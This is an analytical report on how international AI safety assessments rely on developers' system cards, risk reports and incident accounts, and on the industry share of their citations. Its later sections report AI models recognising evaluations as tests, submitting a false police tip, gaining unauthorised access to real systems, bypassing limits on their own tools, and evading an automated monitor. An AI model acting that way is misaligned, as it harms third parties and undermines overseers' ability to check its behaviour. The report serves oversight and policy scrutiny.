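# How international AI assessments depend on evidence held by private developers

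## How international assessments of AI are made

International assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports in which experts from many countries weigh the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to limit it. They are written for governments, which want a common account of the facts before they argue about policy. Two assessments now cover general-purpose AI, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has produced since 2024. The other is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that published a preliminary report in July 2026.

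Both groups mainly read what other people have published, judge how far to trust it and summarise it. Science advice often works this way. The unusual obstacle in AI is that a handful of private companies build the most capable systems, test them first and keep most of the records.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its *developer* is the company that trains it. Before release, the developer usually tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, which is the use of prompting, tools, training and computing power to draw out the most a model can do. The developer then describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a *system card* published with the model. An *outside evaluator* is an organisation, other than the developer, that tests a model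 or reviews the developer's safety claims. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so outsiders can study it without the developer's permission.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The British government, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and housed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government's publication page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

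The model for international AI assessments was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Like the AI assessments, the IPCC synthesises published research, but universities and public agencies gather most of the measurements it relies on. In AI, the situation is nearly the reverse. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). AI assessments therefore apply a method suited to public data in a field where much of the data is private.

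More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Just over 30 of them form the writing team, most from universities and research institutes. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. Its members were nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not nominate a member.

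The UK government published the founding rules in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures*. They define the task as producing "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature". Writers may cite work that has not passed peer review, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals, but they should use only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The writers make no policy recommendations. The Chair makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the text, and advisory panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

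### The UN panel

Governments committed to creating the UN panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 seats with three-year terms. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, both as nominees and throughout their term.

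The panel must give governments one summary report a year, plus briefs on particular themes when it sees a need. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and it excluded military AI. The panel's core task, like that of the Safety Report, is "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

Some people serve on both bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report, which it did in a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. It presented the report to governments in Geneva in July. The United Nations (2026) has announced that the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

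### What the founding documents leave out

Neither body can demand data from a company. The 2024 rules for the Safety Report do not grant this power and probably could not, because they are working procedures for a group of writers and have no legal force over anyone else. The UN resolution is an act of 193 governments, but it does not grant the power either. It allows the panel to form working groups and "consult informally with external experts", who could include a developer's staff. A company could also volunteer its records, but the resolution does not require it to answer questions.

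A company might be willing to show assessors an unpublished test result if they agree to keep the details confidential. Before accepting, a panel would need to decide who may see the file, where it is kept, what the published text may reveal and how other scientists could challenge a conclusion drawn from it. The UN resolution contains no procedure for this, although general UN rules of conduct apply to the UN panel's members as "experts on mission". Under the Safety Report's rules, the process should be open and publicly known, subject to state secrecy and security classification. This is their only clause on confidentiality, and it does not mention commercial secrets.

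There is a reasonable case for relying only on published sources. Anyone can look them up, and the panel is not indebted to any company. The Safety Report's rules also require openness about sources, which is hard to reconcile with a finding based on a document nobody else may read. The drawback is that when a developer decides not to publish something, it also, in effect, decides that the assessors cannot cite it.

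Those rules formally covered only the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any later edition. The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024) shows one later update, in July 2025, which changed the list of panel members.

### From plan to publication: the 2026 edition

Companies were meant to be able to submit evidence to the Safety Report's writers. When the interim version appeared in May 2024, the UK government announced in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024) that the final version would "take on evidence from industry, civil society" and others in the field. The Logic reported in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* that Bengio hoped for submissions from companies. The 2026 edition's description of its process covers planning, drafting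 and review, with companies taking part as reviewers, but mentions no open call for evidence.

Planning ran from February to July 2025. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts of the sections. The writers then merged the sections into a single draft, which went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to senior advisers including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to representatives of industry and civil society. Eighteen companies reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as did about 30 civil society organisations. The writers considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate.

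The leading developers saw the draft before the public did and could correct mistakes about their own systems. Reviewers could choose whether to also supply facts that were not yet public. The British government said that industry and government had no influence over the content of the first edition, and Bengio and colleagues likewise claim full discretion for the writers of the 2026 edition. These assurances concern the drafting, but writers with full control over the text still depend on developers for many of their facts, and some of the sources they cite are the developers' own publications.

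The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026 to inform a summit in India that month. A two-month gap is short for a scientific assessment, but it matters more here because AI changes so quickly. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grows three- to eightfold in a year, roughly the interval between editions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

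The requirement that evidence be published may matter more than the cutoff date. The writers could not use a result that a developer obtained in June 2025 but did not publish, just as they could not use one from January 2026. The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Developers have the largest head start on these risks because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than any available to the public.

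### Information asymmetry and the evidence dilemma

Economists use the term *information asymmetry* when one side in a transaction knows something important that the other does not, such as the faults of a used car. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI in section 3.1 of the 2026 Safety Report. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but policymakers and independent researchers often do not.

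Bengio and colleagues describe two forms of the problem. First, developers usually limit what they disclose about training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. It also hinders safety research. Experiments have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, but outsiders who do not know what data a model was trained on are poorly placed to judge such measures. Second, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so independent scientists cannot build their own copy to check how a developer's choices affected the result.

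Bengio and colleagues use the term *evidence dilemma* for the position of a government that has to decide before the facts are clear. If it acts early, its rules may do nothing or do harm, but if it waits for firm evidence, the damage may come first. The UN panel adopted the term with much the same definition, emphasizing that evidence lags behind the technology.

Some evidence does not exist yet, such as the effect of AI on wages over ten years, and governments can only fund research and wait for it. Other evidence is already in companies' files, and governments will not get it by waiting. Evidence about biological weapons is missing for both reasons. In 2025 several developers released new models with added safeguards because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Nobody yet knows how much that help would matter outside a test,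 but the developers could report in full today how the models performed and how hard the testers tried to draw out their abilities. Bengio and colleagues list information asymmetry and gaps in scientific understanding among the causes of the evidence dilemma, but the shorter definition of the dilemma mentions only that evidence is slow to arrive.

In Section 2.1 of its July 2026 report, the UN panel lists obstacles to measuring AI, starting with information asymmetry. The companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard, and concludes that without an equivalent for AI, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

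The UN panel's claim is stronger than that of Bengio and colleagues, who write in section 3.1 that policymakers "sometimes" lack certain kinds of data. It is not an independent finding, because the panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for it and offers no survey of what government testers in different countries receive. Both reports describe gaps in access to evidence, but neither measures how large they are. Both also describe some progress. Bengio and colleagues point to new transparency and incident-reporting rules in several jurisdictions, which are too recent to judge, and to more capable open-weight models that researchers can study directly.

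Given how prominently the UN panel raises the issue, its absence from the panel's own list of evidence gaps is odd. Section 4.1 names seven areas in which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- economy-wide productivity
- the labour market
- the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors
- the environment
- the global supply chain of AI
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
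- the effects of AI on individuals and societies

The list of seven gaps in section 4.1 does not include a lack of access to developers' data, and no entry mentions this as a cause. The members offer the seven as examples, so the omission does not mean they think the matter unimportant. The list is also organized by subject, while missing company data affects several subjects. Developers' tests are relevant to the biological question, their usage records to productivity and work, and their electricity and water figures to the environment. A government that reads section 4.1 as a research agenda would learn which questions are open, but not which ones a company could help answer from records it already has.

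## What developers know and what they publish

Company records that could help with those questions reach the public mainly through system cards and *risk reports*. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose, and it is often published with passages removed. Developers also occasionally publish accounts of incidents and misuse. All of these documents draw on a much larger body of material, and the developer mostly decides how much of it outsiders see.

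### System cards and risk reports

System cards grew out of model cards, short documents first proposed in 2018 to explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides a card into four groups of information: the system's intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models, while Google publishes model cards and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" for much the same purpose. These documents have no common structure. Two developers can test for the same danger and describe the results so differently that a reader cannot tell which model did worse.

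System cards can cover a wide range of subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers tests for dangerous abilities, the model's behaviour when users break the company's rules, and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that satisfies a test without doing the task. But a card describes one model at the time of its release, and the company releasing the model writes the card.

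A risk report covers a company's models together. Anthropic wrote a pilot version in 2025 and now publishes a report every three to six months. The sabotage chapter of its February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out how a model might do harm, names the models concerned and defends a series of claims about them, for example that they have no coherent dangerous goals. Readers can see from this layout which claims the conclusion depends on, but checking those claims is harder. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined the February chapter on automated research in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the review, METR could use Anthropic material that is not available to the public.

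### An inventory of the evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence that developers hold. Practice varies between companies, and some laws now require parts of the third column.

| Evidence | Question about risk it could answer | What developers usually publish | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Did the model learn from dangerous material, or from the tests later used to judge it? | A general description of sources and training stages | The data, the filtering rules and the detailed training recipe |
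| Unreleased models | How far ahead of public models is the real frontier? | Often nothing, occasionally a rating or a few scores | The models' abilities, their uses and sometimes their existence |
| Full test results | How reliable is a score, and how did the model get it? | Summary scores and chosen examples | Transcripts, failed runs and abandoned tests |
| Tests without safeguards | What could the model do if its protections failed? | Conclusions and some scores | The unprotected model, the most dangerous questions and its answers |
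| Usage records | How often do people misuse the model, and with what effect? | Selected cases and broad statistics | Conversations, and the data needed to estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed |
| Incidents and near misses | How does the model behave when something goes wrong outside a test? | Accounts of some incidents | Logs, minor cases and the details of searches |
| Security | Could someone steal the model or tamper with it? | The general standard of protection | Known weaknesses, attempted break-ins and audit findings |
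| Internal deployment | What can the model reach inside the company, and how much does it speed up AI research? | General statements about use and productivity | Permissions, activity logs and the measurements behind the statements |

How much a summary loses depends on the kind of evidence. A summary of test results can leave out the reason for a score. A *transcript* is the record of everything a model wrote and did during a run. If a model scores zero on a dangerous task, the transcript can show whether it lacked the skill, declined to try or ran into a broken tool. Only a lack of skill is reassuring, but the score is the same in all three cases.

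Safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to find out what a model can do, because the public version usually refuses dangerous requests or has filters that block its answers. A developer can test a version without these protections, which better indicates what would happen if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards. Anthropic describes using such versions as standard for cybersecurity tests.

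Usage records could show what people do with a model in practice, which laboratory tests cannot. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to estimate how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. The company presents these as some of the cases it found. They show that such misuse happens, but to estimate how common it is, an assessor would also need the total number of cases the company found, the volume of use they came from and an estimate of how many it missed.

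*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. It matters because a model that speeds up AI research also helps the next, more capable model arrive sooner. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company also judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Forecasts of AI progress would differ greatly depending on whether the speedup was 1.3 times or 1.9 times, and only Anthropic has the project records needed to calculate it.

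### From a test to a sentence in a system card

The spring 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 for biological weapons risk show how many decisions a developer makes between running a test and publishing a statement about the result.

Developers first decide what to test. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so developers use substitutes such as written questions and planning exercises. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. A trial like this doesn't test the laboratory skill that a real attempt would need, so it could overstate the danger the model poses. It could also understate that danger, because planning is only one of the ways a model might help.

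The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out what the model can do. Testers decide which tools and how much computing power to give the model, whether to switch off its safeguards, and how many attempts to count. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, the developer can report a success rate of 30% or report that the model is able to do the task. Both are true, but the second may be more relevant for a danger that needs only one success. In a trial with people, the result also depends on how skilled they are and how much practice they have had with the model. Too little effort at this stage produces a low score that looks the same as one from a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

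The developer then chooses which results to publish. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, omitted the full results of a behavioural test for which earlier cards had given results. The test used scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic explained that it chose not to report the full results because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests. The company therefore did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation.

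Anthropic's reason for omitting the numbers is scientifically respectable, since a good score from a model that detects it is being tested could mislead readers. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing the omission. But it could have published the numbers with a warning and let other researchers judge how much the problem mattered. Developers will probably give the same reason more often, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

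In a planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. The company announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that level but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

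"Could not rule out" is an honest way to describe an uncertain result, but it covers very different situations. A model may have come close to the limit on a good test, the test may have been too crude to give an answer, or the testers may have run out of time before the launch. A government would respond differently to each, but it cannot tell from the phrase alone which one applies. More recent wording has the same weakness. In a 2026 report quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its older models had called for less stringent biological safeguards, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance". This shows that confidence has fallen, but not how far or on which tests.

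Finally, the developer removes material, some of which would help an attacker, such as the exact questions and the model's best answers. In a risk report, a removed passage can leave a visible gap, and Anthropic tells readers of the public version that it has cut some of the text. When a developer never writes about a test in a system card, readers see no gap.

### What reporting standards would add

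A common standard would partly address this by making omissions visible. Sidhpurwala and colleagues first called for a minimum set of fields for every model card. Their later paper, *Blueprints of Trust*, adds a numbering system for safety hazards, based on the one that security specialists use for software flaws. At present a card mostly records what the company knew on release day. Under the proposed system, each hazard would get an identifier and the developer would update the card as it fixed problems, so readers could follow a hazard over time.

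Their proposal covers AI systems in general. For dangerous-capability tests, the closest equivalent is STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, starting with chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it report, among other things, which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its abilities, how people performed on the same test and how the result affected the company's conclusion. With these details for Claude Opus 4, a reader could begin to tell a near miss from an uninformative test.

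Most of this information already exists when a developer finishes a test, so reporting it should take little extra work. Very little of it would help someone build a weapon. However, complying with a standard would not prove that the entries are true, and a developer could comply fully for five tests while leaving out a sixth. To prevent such omissions, the standard would also have to require a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned.

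### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to 15 July. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest production models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release the model, which it calls Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

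Outside researchers therefore could not test the most capable model the report rated. They could read Anthropic's description of it and the scores the company chose to share. The disclosure was still valuable, because without it an assessor surveying the public models in July would have underestimated how capable the best models were and had no way to notice.

The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that two of the four risk ratings in Anthropic's report became more serious. Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate a strong model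 from a stronger one. The rating then has to rest more on other evidence, such as staff judgement and records of how the company uses its models, which is the hardest kind for outsiders to examine.

The other change concerned biological and chemical weapons. Since May 2025 Anthropic had used classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous answers, to stop its newer models from helping with such weapons. The Next Web reported that these filters had not run on the company's contractor traffic, a total of 133 million conversations, until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months. After finding it, the company changed its February rating to a worse one.

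A company may hold evidence that it has not looked at. This complicates the idea of information asymmetry, which assumes that the better-informed side knows the facts. In this episode, Anthropic held the records that showed the gap, but the rating it published in February did not account for it. No outside reader of the February report could have caught the error, and an international panel that cited the rating would have repeated the error in good faith.

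In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the August report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". His condition is fair. The report contains several facts that embarrass its publisher, which is some evidence of candour, but readers see only the bad news that a company publishes and cannot tell how much it left out.

### The October 2026 account of unintended actions

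On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Although they had the tip in their records, only Anthropic could connect it to a test.

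Two days after that call on the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper groups the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that the model should not have accessed, and getting around limits on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

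Readers have to take the word "minimal" largely on trust. They also have to trust that the company found the important cases. An earlier account by Anthropic, published on 9 September, is relevant to this second point. It describes separate, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left it connected.

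Anthropic first used AI agents to quickly scan about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

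The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, and it recovered all four known incidents. But four cases are a small test for a search of that scale, and an AI reviewer can make systematic mistakes. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the worst of the incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as happening in a simulation. The company's September conclusion that there were "no others" also covers only cases at least as severe as the four. The Philadelphia tip had already happened by then, but Anthropic considers the cases it disclosed in October significantly less severe, so those disclosures are compatible with the September statement.

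The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already asked about the limits of the first search. In a letter following up on Anthropic's reply of 24 August, it complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These were the right questions, since the mistake lay in the choice of transcripts to search, but the office had no means of finding the answers itself.

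Anthropic revised its interpretation of the incidents as well as its count. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. Six weeks later, after re-running the models from points within the transcripts, it concluded that they had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. Anyone who cited the July account would have recorded an accident of configuration instead of the fault in the models that Anthropic described in September. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the worst incident, so other researchers can now test its later interpretation.

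### Reasons for withholding evidence

In a 2026 report, Anthropic states that it removes text from its risk reports if the text could help people misuse AI or would expose business secrets without a "commensurate public benefit".

The misuse argument for withholding information is strongest for dangerous test questions, the model's answers to them and methods of defeating safeguards, because publishing these could cause the harm that the test was meant to measure. The argument is much weaker for the number of attempts, the skill of the participants and the margin of error, which help a scientist far more than an attacker.

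Trade secrecy is a good reason to protect training recipes and the exact mix of training data, because a competitor could copy them without paying to develop them. It is a poor reason to keep failed safety tests secret. A rival might learn a little from them, but so would everyone trying to make AI safer. The phrase "commensurate public benefit" also leaves the company to weigh its commercial interest against the public's. As a partial check, Anthropic asks internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

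Developers have a good security reason to withhold details of a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, whether it is in their own systems or in those of an organisation that a model has affected. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for leaving names out of the October account, and it was sound at the time. But once an agency has repaired its website, the developer can usually publish the same details, so security is a better argument for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy.

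Privacy is mainly a concern for usage records, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. It rules out publishing raw conversations, but counts and rates reveal far less about any one person if the groups are large enough. Most test transcripts contain no customer data.

Anthropic does not list liability or embarrassment among its reasons for withholding information, but any company has both motives. An incident log can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers have grounds to advise against releasing it. This explains caution about disclosing incidents and near misses, but does not show that the caution benefits the public. Embarrassment does not justify withholding anything. Outsiders also find it hard to detect this motive, because an embarrassing passage may well contain a commercial detail that gives the company an acceptable reason to cut it.

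Nearly all of these arguments are against making evidence public, and they are weaker against showing it to a few people who agree to protect it. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic let METR read all the redacted text and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. For the 2026 report, the company promised the unredacted version to "some external reviewers", whom it would choose.

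## How far international assessments rest on industry sources

Assessors who cite a system card rely on its developer's choices about what to include. Bengio and colleagues mark company sources in the reference list of the 2026 Safety Report, so readers can roughly measure how often this happens.

### The asterisk and the count

An asterisk after a reference number marks an *industry-affiliated reference*, meaning that a for-profit AI company published the source or more than half of its authors work for one. The asterisk also appears in the detailed sections, as in "(47*)".

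Of the first 644 entries in the list, 158 (24.5%) have an asterisk. These entries cover the chapter on AI capabilities, the sections on malicious use and part of the section on reliability. The sample leaves out sources that first appear later, including those in the chapter on risk management, so the share for the whole list could be higher or lower.

The asterisks are unevenly spread, with 45 in the first 100 entries and only 12 in entries 301 to 400. Much of the difference is due to the first 39 entries, 31 of which have an asterisk. These entries come from a table of example AI systems, where a company's document often serves only to identify a product such as Gemini 3 Pro. Without them, the industry share of the sample falls to 21%.

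The table below compares three sections on malicious use. It separates industry-affiliated references from other *grey literature*, meaning reports, web pages and preprints that have not passed a journal's peer review. The list has no section headings, so the boundaries are a judgement based on the titles.

| Section (entries) | New sources | Industry-affiliated | Other grey literature | Journals, conference papers and books |
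|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and manipulation (336–441) | 106 | 15 (14%) | 49 (46%) | 42 (40%) |
| Cyberattacks (442–524) | 83 | 28 (34%) | 42 (51%) | 13 (16%) |
| Biological and chemical risks (528–601) | 74 | 13 (18%) | 28 (38%) | 33 (45%) |

The last column classifies sources by place of publication, so it includes a few news items and editorials in scientific journals. All the figures count only new sources, because the writers number each source when they first cite it. A system card cited in the first chapter is not counted again if they use it for biological risks, so the later sections probably rely on industry somewhat more than the figures show. The count also gives a source mentioned once in passing the same weight as one that supports a headline finding.

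The sources marked with an asterisk also come from different kinds of companies. In the biological section, eight of the 13 marked sources are documents by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic about their safety tests, models or policies. In the cyberattack section, at least six of the 28 come from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell protection against attacks and do not train frontier models. To find out how much the report relies on frontier developers, a reader has to check each marked entry.

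### Industry authorship and peer review

Industry authorship and a lack of peer review are separate weaknesses. A university preprint may contain errors that a referee would have caught, but its authors usually have no product to defend. When a company publishes a paper in a good journal, referees have approved it, but they rarely see the company's internal records.

Only a third of the 83 new sources in the cyberattack section are industry-affiliated, but 70 are grey literature of some kind. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues name cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that "now have robust empirical evidence". That claim is defensible for the vulnerabilities themselves, because anyone with the software can check whether a flaw exists. The source list includes a Google post about finding flaws with AI, followed by a US government database entry for one particular flaw. The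 entry can confirm that the flaw was real, but not how much AI contributed to finding it.

None of the 158 marked sources in the sample is a journal article or conference paper. AI companies publish in both, so the most likely explanation is that the writers did not apply their definition to peer-reviewed work. The preprint describing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has an asterisk, but the version in *Nature*, by largely the same team, does not. The asterisk is also missing from the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, and from OpenAI's 2022 conference paper on training models with human feedback.

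All of these meet the stated definition. The 24.5% is therefore closer to the share of non-peer-reviewed industry sources than to the share of all industry sources, which must be higher. There are also errors in the other direction. For example, a survey of the British public about deepfakes has an asterisk, although it was written by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, which is not a company.

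Entries 88 to 194 of the United Nations panel's reference list have no industry marks, although one is a blog post by Google's chief executive. *SynthID-Image*, a Google paper on invisible watermarks for images, appears in both assessments, with an asterisk in the Safety Report but not in the UN panel's list. Despite its mistakes, the Safety Report's system gives readers more help in starting to check for industry sources.

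### Company involvement without an asterisk

The definition depends on who published a source and where its authors work, not on who supplied the data, access or funding.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, has four authors from OpenAI and seven from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it falls below the threshold and has no asterisk. But part of the study analysed real ChatGPT use, which the university researchers could not have done without OpenAI's cooperation. The collaboration made useful research possible, but it also meant that OpenAI could decide which records the researchers worked with.

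Evaluators can depend on developers in a milder way. METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. This arrangement is sensible for a non-profit, because testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive, but a developer could withdraw that support.

Funding is even harder for a reader to notice. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research group whose data both assessments use. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems. To illustrate AI progress, the United Nations panel reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, but it does not mention the funding beside the figure. The FrontierMath entry in the Safety Report has no asterisk. The scores may be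 sound, but readers should know that a company competing for the top score paid for the test.

The biological section also cites two web pages by the Frontier Model Forum without an asterisk. The forum is a non-profit, so a definition based on for-profit companies excludes it, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it to represent frontier developers on safety.

### Three findings and their sources

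Officials with little time will mostly read the executive summary and the list of key developments at the front of the Safety Report. Neither has reference numbers, so neither has asterisks. To tell whether a statement comes from a company, a reader must rely on its wording or match it by subject to the reference list.

One headline finding concerns the safeguards that developers added in 2025 in case their models could help novices make biological weapons. The reference list includes Anthropic's report on activating stricter protections, OpenAI's post on preparing for future biological capabilities and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All three have an asterisk. It is hard to see what the writers could have cited instead, because although the companies announced the safeguards publicly, only they could report why they added them.

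In 2024 RAND, an independent research institute, compared plans for biological attacks that teams wrote with and without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's own experiment that year found at most a mild benefit from its model. This agreement is some reason not to dismiss company tests automatically. However, both experiments used much weaker models than those of 2025, so they cannot confirm the later finding.

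Bengio and colleagues word this finding in two ways. In the executive summary, they write that developers added safeguards after "they could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices, which makes clear that the judgement was the developers' own. Among the key developments, they write that "pre-deployment testing" could not rule the possibility out. They do not say there who did the testing, so a reader could take this for an independent laboratory's result.

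The difference in wording is larger for the finding that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Among the key developments, Bengio and colleagues attribute this finding to "security analyses by AI companies". In the executive summary, they drop the attribution and state more firmly, on the same evidence, that criminal groups and state-associated attackers "are actively using" general-purpose AI.

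Most of the directly relevant entries are threat reports by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's describes a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage, based on conversations that the company could see but outsiders could not. The list also includes threat assessments by the US intelligence community and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which have no asterisk. These would be much stronger corroboration if the agencies had gathered their own evidence than if they had relied on the companies' reports. The United Nations panel's version is vaguer about the source. It states that criminals and other bad actors "have been documented" using AI in cyberattacks, but does not say who documented them.

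A third finding rests on independent work. According to the key developments, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The matching source is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which has no asterisk. METR timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated how long a task each model could complete at a given success rate. Other researchers can dispute the choice of tasks or try a similar experiment on publicly available models. The cited version is a preprint, which shows that grey literature can be easier to check than a polished company report.

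Bengio and colleagues present the METR result as fact, without indicating its source. The UN panel is more careful with its related figure for how fast the length of such tasks is growing, which it attributes to "one study". The panel's reference list includes METR's results page, so both reports appear to rely on the same small organisation. A government reading both should not count them as two independent confirmations.

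Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the wording of the summaries what kind of source a claim rests on. Bengio and colleagues state an independent measurement and a company's account of its own users with the same confidence, and they attribute the company's account in one place but not in another. Moving the asterisks into the summaries would add only a few characters per page.

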